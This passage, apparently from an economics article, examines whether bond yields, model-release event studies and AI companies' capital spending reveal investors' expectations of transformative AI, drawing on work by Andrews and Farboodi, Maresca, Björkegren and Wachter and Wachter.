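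Explosive growth need not benefit everyone, since average consumption in the example rises tenfold while most people lose. In practice, though, it may well do so. Wages soared in Nordhaus's simulation, and workers who expected this would have little reason to save. Governments could also redistribute. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin hoped that growth this fast would create so much wealth that institutions could pass some of it on to everyone.

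Even a little redistribution would raise interest rates sharply. If the government in the example took 5 percent of the owners' future consumption and divided it among the workers, each worker would consume about $71,000 in ten years instead of $40,000. The rate at which workers were willing to lend would rise from −1.2 to 4.7 percent, even if the owners could not borrow. So inequality could keep rates low during explosive growth only if investors expected both tight limits on borrowing and a government that shared almost none of the gains.

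A much less extreme combination could keep a 10 percent chance of this future from showing up in yields. That chance would add 0.94 percentage points to the ten-year yield if everyone shared the tenfold gain equally, but would lower it by about a quarter of a point if the workers set bond prices. The true effect could lie anywhere in between, depending on how far the owners' borrowing offset the workers' saving.

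Workers with some savings can also protect themselves by buying shares in the companies that might replace them. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper that AI generated for the Federal Reserve Board economist Andrew Chen, proposes this as a reason for the high prices of AI shares. In the model, investors cannot buy privately held AI capital, so they pay extra for publicly traded AI shares. If anxious investors are doing this, they are putting less of their money into bonds. Maresca's mechanism would then depend mainly on people who can buy bonds but not shares, and households without shares tend to have little wealth of any kind.

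### A race to own AI

In Maresca's 2025 model, by contrast, interest rates rise sharply because households compete for wealth before AI arrives. Each household's share of the AI labour that replaces human workers is proportional to its capital when transformative AI arrives, raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, a household with 10 percent more capital gets 10 percent more AI labour, while if λ is zero, every household gets the same amount and has no reason to compete.

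Only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour, so bonds are a poor substitute. If a machine returns 3 percent a year and the extra claim on AI labour from owning it is worth another 7 percent, nobody will hold a bond that pays less than 10 percent. Maresca calculated the resulting interest rates for two sets of forecasts, one based on Ajeya Cotra's and the other on those from the forecasting site Metaculus.

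| Strength of competition (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra (%) | 30-year rate, Cotra (%) | One-year rate, Metaculus (%) | 30-year rate, Metaculus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 7.21 | 3.07 | 5.66 |
| 1 | 9.85 | 12.22 | 16.34 | 12.47 |
| 2 | 10.50 | 12.88 | 17.70 | 14.11 |
| 4 | 10.87 | 13.29 | 18.51 | 15.44 |

Most of the increase comes from having any competition at all. Everyone in the model starts equally rich and saves the same amount, so nobody gets ahead, and all would be better off if they could agree to stop competing. They begin by saving about 80 percent of output, which Maresca concedes is extreme, so the size of the effect deserves little trust.

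The direction of the effect also depends on the rule that bonds do not count toward an investor's share of the gains from AI. If AI companies or governments divided those gains according to total wealth, bonds would be as useful as machines for securing a larger share. The bond rate would then stay close to the return on capital, which falls in the model as people accumulate more capital. The same race for a larger share could therefore push real rates down.

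According to Blockworks, Maresca has said that the 2025 and 2026 papers mark the two ends of the range of theoretical possibilities. In both, people who fear losing their wages save more, and the interest rate depends on what they can buy. Yields rise if everyone can buy capital and only capital will matter, because people then avoid bonds, but yields fall if many people can buy only bonds. Five-year real yields of about 2.7 percent in early December 2026 show that nothing like the 2025 model's race to buy capital was under way. That is evidence against a widespread expectation of transformative AI only if people who expected it would join such a race.

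### Rich savers

Real rates fell for about four decades while the world became richer. Cowen's column described the conventional view that this is normal, because wealthier societies have more to lend and lending becomes safer. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) applies a version of this to AI. In the paper, AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it, and their savings eventually lower the interest rate.

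The owners in this model value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. Once the economy has settled down, the real rate is

*R* = ρ/(1 + θ*W*),

where *W* is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire to hold it. If ρ is 4 percent and θ*W* is 1, the rate is 2 percent. If AI then triples their wealth, the rate falls to 1 percent.

This mechanism does well against the reply about wealthy investors, because the wealthy do the extra saving. It has more trouble with timing, because moving to the richer economy requires an investment boom, during which companies' demand for funds pushes the real rate up. The lower rate comes only after they have installed enough capital. Investors who expected this sequence should accept a low yield for the later years but demand a higher one for the next few. The model therefore fits the rise in real yields during 2026 better than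 it explains how rates could have stayed low while investors expected a transformation.

Caballero's mechanism can also lower rates only so far. The formula never gives a rate below zero, so greater wealth can lower a 2 percent rate by at most 2 points. The formula also describes an economy in which the owners' consumption has stopped growing. While their consumption is growing, each point of growth adds a point to the rate, and an ordinary desire for wealth could offset only a small part of what 30 percent growth would add.

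### Safer government debt

Everything so far concerns the return on a perfectly safe loan, but Treasury bonds are only as safe as the government's finances. Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good news about AI should make investors more confident that the government can repay its debt, and so lower the yield they require.

The argument depends on tax revenue responding more to growth than spending does. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect. Revenue rises with incomes, but the number of people who qualify for Medicare depends mainly on age, and pensions already being paid rise only with prices.

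Lustig and his colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt, now about $32 trillion, and lower nominal Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. Elsewhere in the article they give 1.01 points, so the size of the fall is uncertain. They attribute 0.39 points of the larger figure to lower expected inflation, 0.44 to a lower term premium and 0.17 to investors valuing Treasuries more highly as a safe, convenient asset. Lower expected inflation would not reduce real yields, so yields on inflation-linked bonds would fall by less, perhaps 0.6 points at most.

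A fall of that size is close to what a 10 percent chance of transformative AI would add in the milder case. An investor could therefore raise both the chance of transformative AI and the forecast for ordinary growth, and the ten-year real yield might hardly move.

The same mechanism could not keep real rates low if investors confidently expected explosive growth. Lustig and his colleagues assume that in the long run the real rate on safe lending rises one for one with growth, as in the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, so an extra 28 points of growth would raise that rate by 28 points. Better public finances can remove only the extra yield that investors now demand for risk, which is a few points at most.

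Congress could also undo the improvement. Kung and Paron point out that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the internet boom within a couple of years. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate in a working paper that AI could reduce American deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it causes could cancel more than half of the saving (reported in Bove 2026).

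### Expected extinction

Most of these mechanisms would not apply if investors expected AI to kill everyone. New goods would be useless without customers, and nobody would gain from racing to own AI or from holding wealth for its own sake. Better public finances would not make bonds attractive to investors who expected to die before being repaid. Inequality would matter much less because rich and poor alike would die. Low real rates are therefore stronger evidence against investors expecting extinction than against their expecting rapid growth.

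Saving against a bad outcome is the exception, because an investor who fears extinction may also fear an AI disaster that leaves people alive but poor. With σ at 2, a 3.3 percent chance that consumption halves would offset the effect of a 10 percent chance of extinction, so an investor who believed in both dangers could accept an ordinary yield.

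## How have bond yields moved when new AI models were released?

In theory, real yields could rise or fall if investors came to expect transformative AI. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around the release of new AI models and found that long-term yields tended to fall.

### Measuring changes in place of levels

In an event study, economists measure how far a price moved around the dates when a certain kind of news arrived, and average the movements. Suppose the ten-year real yield is 1.8 percent, and nobody knows whether it would be 1 or 2 percent if investors ignored AI. A laboratory releases a new model and the yield rises to 1.9 percent. The yield without AI has probably changed little in a few weeks, so an economist can study the rise of 0.1 percentage points without knowing what that yield is. This avoids the main difficulty with inferring a probability from the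 level of yields.

The method could in principle detect small changes in belief. If investors raised their estimated chance of transformative AI within a decade from 10 to 11 percent, the ten-year yield would rise by up to 0.11 percentage points.

Other news also moves yields, which makes a response to AI releases hard to detect. A yield that typically moves by 0.06 percentage points a day will move by about a third of a point over 30 trading days for reasons unrelated to AI. Averaging over 30 releases reduces this noise to about 0.06 points, if the periods do not overlap and other important news does not tend to arrive at the same times. An average response of 0.1 points would be barely detectable.

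### Thirty releases from four laboratories

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major new version of its main model, from ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. These four laboratories appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, which ranks models by having people choose between their answers.

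Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it. They included the days before release because some outsiders see a model before the public does. For example, the testing organisation METR had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release.

Treasury yields at some maturities fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points after new AI models were released, and they were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop.

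Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. To deal with this, Andrews and Farboodi estimated the equation

Δ*y*ₜ = Σ_τ Σ_*j* α_*j* **1**[*t* = τ + *j*] + ε_*t*,

where Δ*y*ₜ is the change in a yield on day *t*, τ stands for each release date in turn, and *j* runs from −30 to 30. The bracketed term is one if day *t* falls *j* trading days after release τ and zero otherwise. (A negative *j* means before the release.) The coefficient α_*j* is then the typical change at that distance from a release, ε_*t* is everything else, and the sum of the coefficients is the total movement. If a day falls ten days after one release and five days before another, the equation attributes part of that day's change to each. This is strictly correct only if every release has the same effect and the effects add up.

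They tested in two ways whether chance could explain the falls. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real set, and counts how often they produce movements as extreme as those observed. The time-shift test keeps the real dates and slides the yield data up to 199 trading days earlier or later. It allows for laboratories rushing out models in response to a rival's release, but it assumes that yields behaved similarly throughout the period. It also excludes releases after 7 July 2025, because it needs many months of later data.

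The table shows the probability of results at least this extreme if releases were unrelated to yields. Andrews and Farboodi corrected these probabilities for the number of bonds they tested.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news about AI progress | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
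| 17 with good news about AI progress | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 with bad news about AI progress | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases together, only one of the four results is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Also correcting for having tried two windows doubles its p-value to 0.078, so it is no longer significant. The evidence that yields fell across all releases is therefore moderate at best.

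### Good and bad news about AI progress

The results are stronger when the releases are separated by what they seemed to show about AI. Andrews and Farboodi used a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that asks when a single system will pass a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted a release as good news about the pace of progress if the median forecast date moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. Yields fell around the good-news releases and did not move significantly around the others.

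A significant result for 17 releases and an insignificant one for 13 do not by themselves show that the two groups differ. For a more direct test, Andrews and Farboodi ranked all 30 releases by the change in the forecast and again by the change in yields. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the two rankings had a strong correlation of 0.61 with the shorter window. With the longer window, the correlation was only 0.22 and could easily have been chance.

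Another oddity is that good news lowered yields but bad news did not raise them. This may be because the "bad" releases were merely less good. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 points around the bad-news ones. But the probability was already above 95 percent by the autumn of 2023, so these averages come almost entirely from the first few releases. For nine of the 13 bad-news dates, the probability did not change.

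The falls around good news held up in several other checks. They kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, although dropping some combinations made them statistically insignificant. They did this partly to see whether the result depended on 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Longer-term yields still fell significantly after adjustments for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. The falls at long maturities were also unusual compared with movements around Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and employment reports, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. They appeared in each of the three periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025), though with less precision.

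Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around good-news releases, though several AI laboratories use Nvidia's chips. If the news was important enough to change the price of 20-year government bonds, one might expect it to have moved Nvidia's shares too.

### From yields to growth and extreme outcomes

To convert the falls into beliefs, Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model in which one representative investor sets all prices. The model covers the real interest rate for loans that start ten years after a release and last for *n* years. In the notation used earlier for the Ramsey rule, that rate changes by approximately

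Δδ + σΔ*g* − ½σ²*n*Δ*v*,

where δ is the annual chance of an extreme outcome, *g* is expected growth, and *v* is the uncertainty about AI's effect on growth. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs savings. The first two terms move the rate by the same amount for loans of every length, whereas the effect of uncertainty grows with *n* because a mistake about the growth rate compounds.

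Yields fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, and the fall was nearly the same at every maturity. Uncertainty therefore seemed to play little part. If the whole fall reflected growth and σ is 2, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points per release. If it all reflected extreme outcomes, they lowered the annual chance of such outcomes by 0.098 percentage points per release. Any mixture of the two that adds up to the same fall would fit the data equally well.

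At longer maturities, the prices of ordinary bonds rose by a larger percentage than those of inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity. If investors had only become less worried that a bond's payment would be worthless to them, both prices would have risen by the same percentage. The difference suggests that investors also came to expect lower inflation in the distant future.

Andrews and Farboodi have little confidence in these conversions. Multiplied by 30 releases, the conversions imply a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth or 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, which the two researchers call surprisingly large. They also find some of the model's assumptions implausible, such as that people can insure each other against every risk. Yields could instead have fallen because investors expected AI's gains to go to other people, because the rich would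 save more, or because the government's debts looked safer. The cost of insuring against an American government default showed no consistent movement around releases, which is some evidence against the last explanation. The data are not enough to show which of the remaining explanations is right.

### How the conclusion changed between versions

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the paper, reached a gloomier conclusion. Its abstract suggested that investors took AI's effects on growth seriously but that recent releases might have made them more pessimistic about the direction of those effects. The sample was 15 releases in 2023 and 2024, including some from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

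| Version | Releases | Fall in annual chance of an extreme outcome (points per release) | Or fall in expected annual growth, σ = 2 (points per release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 | 0.132 | 0.066 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 0.208 | 0.104 |
| July 2026 | 30 | 0.098 | 0.049 |

Andrews and Farboodi mistakenly calculated the first row's figures from a longer sample than the one they described, and corrected the mistake in September 2025. The 2025 versions used ordinary Treasury yields for the fifth to tenth years after a release, while the 2026 version, shown in the last row, used inflation-linked yields for the eleventh to twentieth. The last row's estimates are therefore mostly about the years after 2036.

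Andrews and Farboodi had expected that if releases carried important news, yields would move unusually far around them, sometimes up and sometimes down. In the 2025 versions, only the direction of the movements was unusual, not their size. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews called the fall in yields "very, very surprising". (The article reports that bond prices fell, but lower yields mean higher prices.) Farboodi suggested that investors might be worried about lost jobs and rising inequality, but stressed that she had no specific evidence for this.

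The result reached a wider public through Andrews and Farboodi (2025), *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, and many readers took it to mean that investors did not expect transformative AI. In April 2026, Lustig, Kung and Paron wrote that the result was conventionally read as bad news for AI optimism, then offered their own explanation based on public debt. The July 2026 version no longer favours the pessimistic interpretation. It concludes that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since yields fell mainly when forecasters thought progress was speeding up, but it leaves open whether investors expect AI to raise or lower growth.

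### Open and closed models

All 30 releases are of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or its partners. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied 24 closed and 23 open-weight models released between November 2022 and August 2025, including Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and models from the French company Mistral. Its window was 15 trading days on each side of a release.

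After closed releases, 30-year Treasury yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found. After open releases, they were 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. Inflation-linked yields moved less, falling by 0.07 to 0.10 points after closed releases and rising by 0.07 to 0.09 after open ones. Across all 47 models, the average effect was close to zero.

The rise after open releases is less certain than the difference between the two groups, because the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend in some tests. Björkegren found no comparable difference between stronger and weaker models, or between Chinese and other open models. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which is the main division in Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 paper. The samples and bonds are not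 identical, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other, but the good-news result clearly depends on which releases are included. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fell around good news, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around releases of both. If the opposite movements in yields are real, investors were probably reacting to something other than the approach of transformative AI. For example, open models might lead many more companies to borrow and invest, or spread the profits more widely. Björkegren also allows that the two kinds of release may have coincided with different market movements by chance.

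### Overlapping windows and other news

The 30 windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period has only about 800. The average trading day therefore falls in more than two windows, and the average day in 2025 falls in nearly four. This overlap leaves few days outside the windows for comparison, and the 30 releases provide much less independent evidence than 30 widely spaced releases would.

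In Björkegren's sample, the windows for open and closed models sometimes almost coincide. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so the two windows share 29 of their 31 trading days, and yields cannot have risen around one release and fallen around the other. The equation can separate the two effects only on the assumption that each resembles the effect of other releases of the same kind. Simple medians, which do not rely on this assumption, also show yields falling by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rising by a similar amount around open ones, but they do not account for the overlap.

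Another problem is that yields in the 2026 paper start to fall 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before a release. Some information does leak, but METR got access to GPT-4.5 only seven days ahead, and Björkegren notes that betting on GPT-5's release date picked up four days before it came out. The early fall could reflect rumours about a model's quality, but it could also appear if some releases happened to come during a general fall in yields.

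The ordinary ten-year yield fell by about a percentage point in November and December 2023, as inflation slowed and investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates. Three of the 30 releases came between 3 November and 6 December. If yields fell by 0.6 points in the window around each of those three, that would lower a simple average over all 30 releases by 0.06 points, more than half of the reported effect. This episode could therefore explain much of the effect, but not all of it, because the results still point the same way when any three dates are left out.

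The consistent direction is also suspicious because one release after another should not surprise investors in the same direction for three years. If new models reliably lowered yields, traders could buy bonds whenever a release seemed near and sell them a few weeks later, and their buying would soon remove the pattern. The pattern could persist if each model was better than investors had expected, or if few people had noticed it before July 2025.

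### What a change says about the level

Event studies do not require an estimate of the ordinary interest rate, but as a result they show very little about how likely investors think transformative AI is. At the upper limit, a rise in the ten-year probability from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.10 percentage points to a ten-year yield, and a rise from 20 to 21 percent adds 0.13, a difference too small to detect in data this noisy.

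A fall in yields can only set a minimum for the earlier probability, because investors cannot lower a probability below zero. If the falls came entirely from a declining chance of extreme outcomes, adding them up implies that investors in late 2022 saw an annual chance of at least 2.93 percent for the years after 2032, or about 26 percent over a decade. Long-term real yields were then about 1.4 percent, so the rate without AI would have been about −1.5 percent. By late 2025 the chance would have been close to zero and long-term real yields were about 2.5 percent, so the rate without AI would have risen by four points in three years. That is hard to believe, and the sum is especially doubtful because the windows overlap. Still, if the falls show that investors were losing faith in transformative AI, investors must have given it some chance beforehand.

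If good news about AI lowers yields for another reason, such as fear of losing income to the owners of AI, then low yields are no longer evidence that investors doubt transformative AI. News of explosive growth might still raise yields, but none of these releases brought such news. If the falls were due to chance or other news, the event studies add no evidence beyond the level of yields, which at the end of 2022 was compatible with any probability of transformative AI from zero to about 20 percent.

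## Are bond markets a reliable guide to so unusual an event?

Even if bond investors think transformative AI before 2036 is very unlikely, other people have reason to agree only if investors are good at judging such things. Chow and colleagues argued in their 2023 post that markets usually are, and many critics disputed this claim more than the economics of interest rates.

### Three explanations for a low yield

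According to the efficient market hypothesis, a security's price already reflects all public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market consistently by trading on that information. Chow and colleagues make a modest version of this claim. They think the current price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test market efficiency on its own. The test needs a model of the right price, and if the actual price differs, the model may be wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. Chow and colleagues acknowledge it, yet they offer only two explanations for low real rates, that transformative AI is a long way off or that the market is inefficient. A third is that investors do expect transformative AI, but the Ramsey rule is wrong about how they would respond. For this reason, Maresca,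 in the abstract on Marginal Revolution, advises caution about treating long-term yields as forecasts of AI.

The same problem discourages traders. To profit from knowing that transformative AI is coming, they must also know how it will affect bond yields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, made this point in the comments on the 2023 post *AGI and the EMH*. He asked readers to imagine they had foreseen the 2020 pandemic and to work out what real interest rates should have done. Share prices fell sharply, then rose even more steeply, and high inflation followed. He knew of nobody who had predicted that sequence. A trader who is sure that transformative AI is coming but unsure whether it will raise or lower yields has little reason to bet on them.

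### The case for trusting bond prices

Chow and colleagues find it hard to believe that professional investors would overlook a large error in real interest rates, mainly because so much money is at stake. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its *duration*, which averaged about four years for privately held Treasuries. If real rates were three points too low, correcting them would cut the value of those bonds by about 12 percent, or about $2 trillion in a $17 trillion market. If only bonds with more than ten years left were affected, the loss would be $1 trillion.

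The trillion dollars is the combined loss of everyone who owns the bonds, but traders can profit only from the bonds they have bet against. The figure also assumes an error of three points. A ten percent chance of transformative AI would add about one point at most, so the loss would be about a third as large, and traders would find the error much harder to recognise.

Chow and colleagues also give two examples of market foresight. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. In 1954, by their account, lithium producers' shares rose by 461 percent after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests. Armen Alchian, an economist at the research organisation RAND, concluded from share prices that the bomb contained lithium, and RAND's leaders suppressed his paper. In both cases, some people already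 knew the answer, and their trades may have revealed it. AI laboratory employees also know things that investors don't, but none of them knows whether transformative AI will arrive in 2034.

The pandemic is a closer comparison, and the commenters disagreed about it. American share prices began to fall on 20 February 2020. Some forum users had been discussing the danger since late January and were stocking up on supplies by early February, so one of them concluded that investors had done worse than her friends. Another commenter noticed that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries besides China each had ten or more new cases. Investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading abroad. Waiting was sensible in a pandemic, but if investors treat AI the same way, yields will rise only once the transformation is visibly under way, and low yields nine years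 ahead would be little evidence against it.

### Betting on an event that makes money useless

A trader who takes transformative AI more seriously than the rest of the market can profit from that view only if other investors come to share it in time. The ten-year bond described earlier is worth $819 if nobody expects transformative AI, and $737 if investors see a 10 percent chance that its $1,000 payment will be useless to them. A trader who alone believes in this chance can borrow the bond, sell it for $819 and invest the money at the same 2 percent. If transformative AI does not arrive, the trader has $1,000 after ten years and owes $1,000. If it does arrive, any profit is useless. But if other investors change their minds in time, the trader can buy the bond back for $737 and keep the $82 difference.

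Yudkowsky objected that bond prices show only what investors expect other investors to believe in the next few years. A fund manager has little reason to bet on extinction, since he would not survive to profit from it and would probably lose his job if it did not happen.

Chow and colleagues replied that this argument would apply to any mispricing, since anyone who bets against a wrong price needs it to move towards the right one eventually. They asked their critics to explain why AI is different. Sudden extinction, at least, is different because nobody would be left to pay a trader who had foreseen it. A trader who foresees a bankruptcy can profit when the company fails and its shares become worthless, even if nobody agreed beforehand.

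The reply is stronger if AI changes the world over several years. One commenter thought that before any final catastrophe, growth would likely accelerate and AI would likely contribute to terrorism or wars. In that case, interest rates would rise while traders could still enjoy their profits. Low yields, like productivity statistics, are therefore better evidence against a gradual transformation than against a sudden one.

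The argument is harder to apply to extinction. Low yields are fairly good evidence that investors do not expect it, but investors have very little incentive to find out whether they should.

People who expect transformative AI soon can benefit from that belief by spending more now, without waiting for the market to agree. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists with this belief should borrow cheaply and give the money to AI safety research. Commenters replied that hardly anyone will lend a large sum for 15 years or more without security. Extra spending by a few believers would also be too small to affect yields. For yields to move, savers in general would have to change their habits.

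### Who trades long-term bonds

Even traders who expect their bet to pay off in time may have to wait years. Chow and colleagues calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in interest rates would earn 162 percent for an investor in a fund that uses borrowed money to bet against Treasuries. A commenter pointed out that over ten years this is only about 10 percent a year, roughly what ordinary share funds had been earning, and that the bet would lose heavily if rates fell. He thought Nvidia shares were a simpler way to bet on AI.

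Since then, the success of a bet against bonds has depended heavily on its timing. Yields on ten-year inflation-linked bonds drifted down for two years after October 2023, so a bet against them made that month would have gone badly over that period. A bet against 30-year bonds at the end of 2022 would have done well, because their real yield roughly doubled by December 2026. A bond with a single payment due after 30 years would have lost about 30 percent of its real value. But the gain from betting against it may have been unrelated to transformative AI.

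Many large bondholders own bonds for reasons unrelated to their expectations about AI. One commenter thought that banks and pension funds held most government debt because regulations effectively required it, though he gave no figures. Even if a pension fund's managers think the world may have ended by 2045, they cannot easily stop preparing for payments due that year. Other investors can still move the price, but they need more money to do it. Chow and colleagues answered that government bond markets are among the most liquid in the world. Liquidity makes bonds cheap to trade, but investors must still be willing to hold a losing position for a decade.

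A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund said in 2023 that nobody in that market was discussing a massive AI-driven increase in growth. In his experience, traders rarely considered even known events more than a year or two ahead. He also expected that if yields rose now because of a boom expected in ten years, more expensive borrowing would weaken the economy, and the Federal Reserve would respond by cutting rates and perhaps buying bonds. That is plausible if only bond traders expect the boom. If households and companies expected it too, they would spend more, and the Fed would have to raise rates to control inflation.

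Chow and colleagues named two prominent investors who had considered the question. Cathie Wood expected human-level AI within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30 to 50 percent a year. Masayoshi Son had raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

Bond investors have since taken more interest in AI. An investor commentary on Advisor Perspectives (2026) interpreted high long-term yields in June as a sign that investors expected AI to support faster growth, although it expressed doubt that the gains would be large. Such commentary is about better productivity growth, however, and investors can weigh that possibility carefully without estimating the chance of 30 percent growth.

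### What AI companies' spending implies

AI companies seem far more optimistic than bond investors. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much more productive AI must become to justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion, and the paper estimates $1,090 billion for 2027. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* reports that companies raised their capital spending plans by 131 percent between May 2025 and May 2026.

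In the model, the AI sector's output is

*Y* = *z*^(1−α)*K*^α,

where *z* is productivity, *K* is capital and α is one third. Companies add capital until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover wear, at 25 percent a year, and the 15 percent return that investors require. The amount of capital they want is then proportional to *z*, so if productivity doubles, they want twice as much.

Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. At 25 percent wear, the companies must have had $620 billion of capital. If productivity then rises by a factor *B*, their total spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars, is

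620 × [0.25 + (*B* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*B*].

The terms cover the first year's wear, the expansion, and three more years of wear on the larger stock. Actual and projected spending totals $2,452 billion, which gives a *B* of about 2.7. The companies are therefore investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive.

To look further ahead, Wachter and Wachter suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each of 2029 and 2030.

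| Scenario | Further booms | Probability (%) | AI share of output (%) | Extra GDP by 2030 (%) | Extra growth (% a year, compounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50 | 19 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Singularity | 2 | 25 | 39 | 58 | 6.8 |

Wachter and Wachter calculate the 8.3 percent a year for the last scenario by dividing the total by seven years, without compounding. Even the moderate scenario adds about eight times as much to output by 2030 as Acemoglu expected AI to add to productivity in ten years. But average growth in the "singularity" scenario is far below explosive growth, and the "transformative" scenario resembles a strong version of the internet boom.

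Wachter and Wachter assume the probabilities rather than infer them from the investment data. They chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, and they assume that the possibility of further booms had no effect on spending before 2028. Only the 2.7 is inferred from what companies are doing. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* partly reflects this distinction, since it calls the spending a good measure of AI firms' beliefs but lists the boom probabilities among the paper's assumptions.

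In Wachter and Wachter's model, the chance of an AI boom after 2030 is 4 percent a year. They infer this figure from share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500 cost about 94 times its annual dividends. If investors require a real return of 8 percent, dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year to justify that price. Wachter and Wachter attribute all of this growth to AI booms. If 2 percentage points of it were ordinary growth, the yearly chance of a boom would fall to about 3 percent.

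The companies may also be wrong. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* attributes the spending to a stock market bubble and expects much of it to disappear if hopes of future profits fade. Wachter and Wachter also consider this possibility, and write that if the expected boom fails to materialise, the result will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history." They also consider whether the companies are racing for shares of a market that they cannot all win. To test this, they repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so a race alone would not easily explain the spending.

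Even if expectations of AI revenue are accurate, the model could overstate the effect on GDP. It holds the rest of the economy's output fixed, so everything the AI sector sells is a net addition. If customers pay for AI by spending less on other things, companies could earn enough to justify their data centres while GDP rose by much less than their AI revenue.

In Caballero's model, optimism can be partly self-fulfilling. High share prices encourage companies to build, and once they have built enough, high investment is rational even without the original optimism. If confidence collapses before that point, the economy returns to its old path, whereas a later collapse lowers share prices but leaves the capital in place. Spending therefore depends on how long people stay optimistic as well as on how good the technology is.

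### Why high investment and moderate yields can both be right

In Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of AI booms raises the safe real rate by only about half a percentage point and the extra return on risky assets by about three percentage points. These figures describe a future economy that AI already dominates, where each boom almost doubles consumption in a year. If a boom has a 4 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one within a decade is about one in three.

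The effect on rates is small because the model separates the wish to smooth consumption over time from dislike of risk, whereas the Ramsey rule combines both in σ. Wachter and Wachter hold the first fixed and vary risk aversion, which governs how much people save as a precaution. With risk aversion of 1, as in Chow and colleagues' calibration, the booms add about 2 percentage points to the safe rate. They add 0.5 points with risk aversion of 3 and less than 0.1 with 6. A low or moderate yield may therefore reveal even less about investors' expectations than the earlier calculations suggested.

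The half-point estimate leaves out the 50 percent chances in 2029 and 2030. Including them in the same formula, with AI at 8 percent of the economy and risk aversion of 3, raises the one-year rate by about 2.5 percentage points in each of those years. That would add about half a point to a ten-year yield. The total effect might then approach one point, similar to the rise in real yields during 2026.

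Bonds and data centres also pay off over different periods. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI servers last about four years, so most equipment bought in 2026 has to pay for itself by about 2030. Buildings and power connections last longer, but data-centre spending depends mainly on revenue expected this decade, whereas a ten-year bond yield depends on expected growth up to 2036. An investor could expect AI companies to prosper until 2030 and still doubt that growth will become explosive afterwards.

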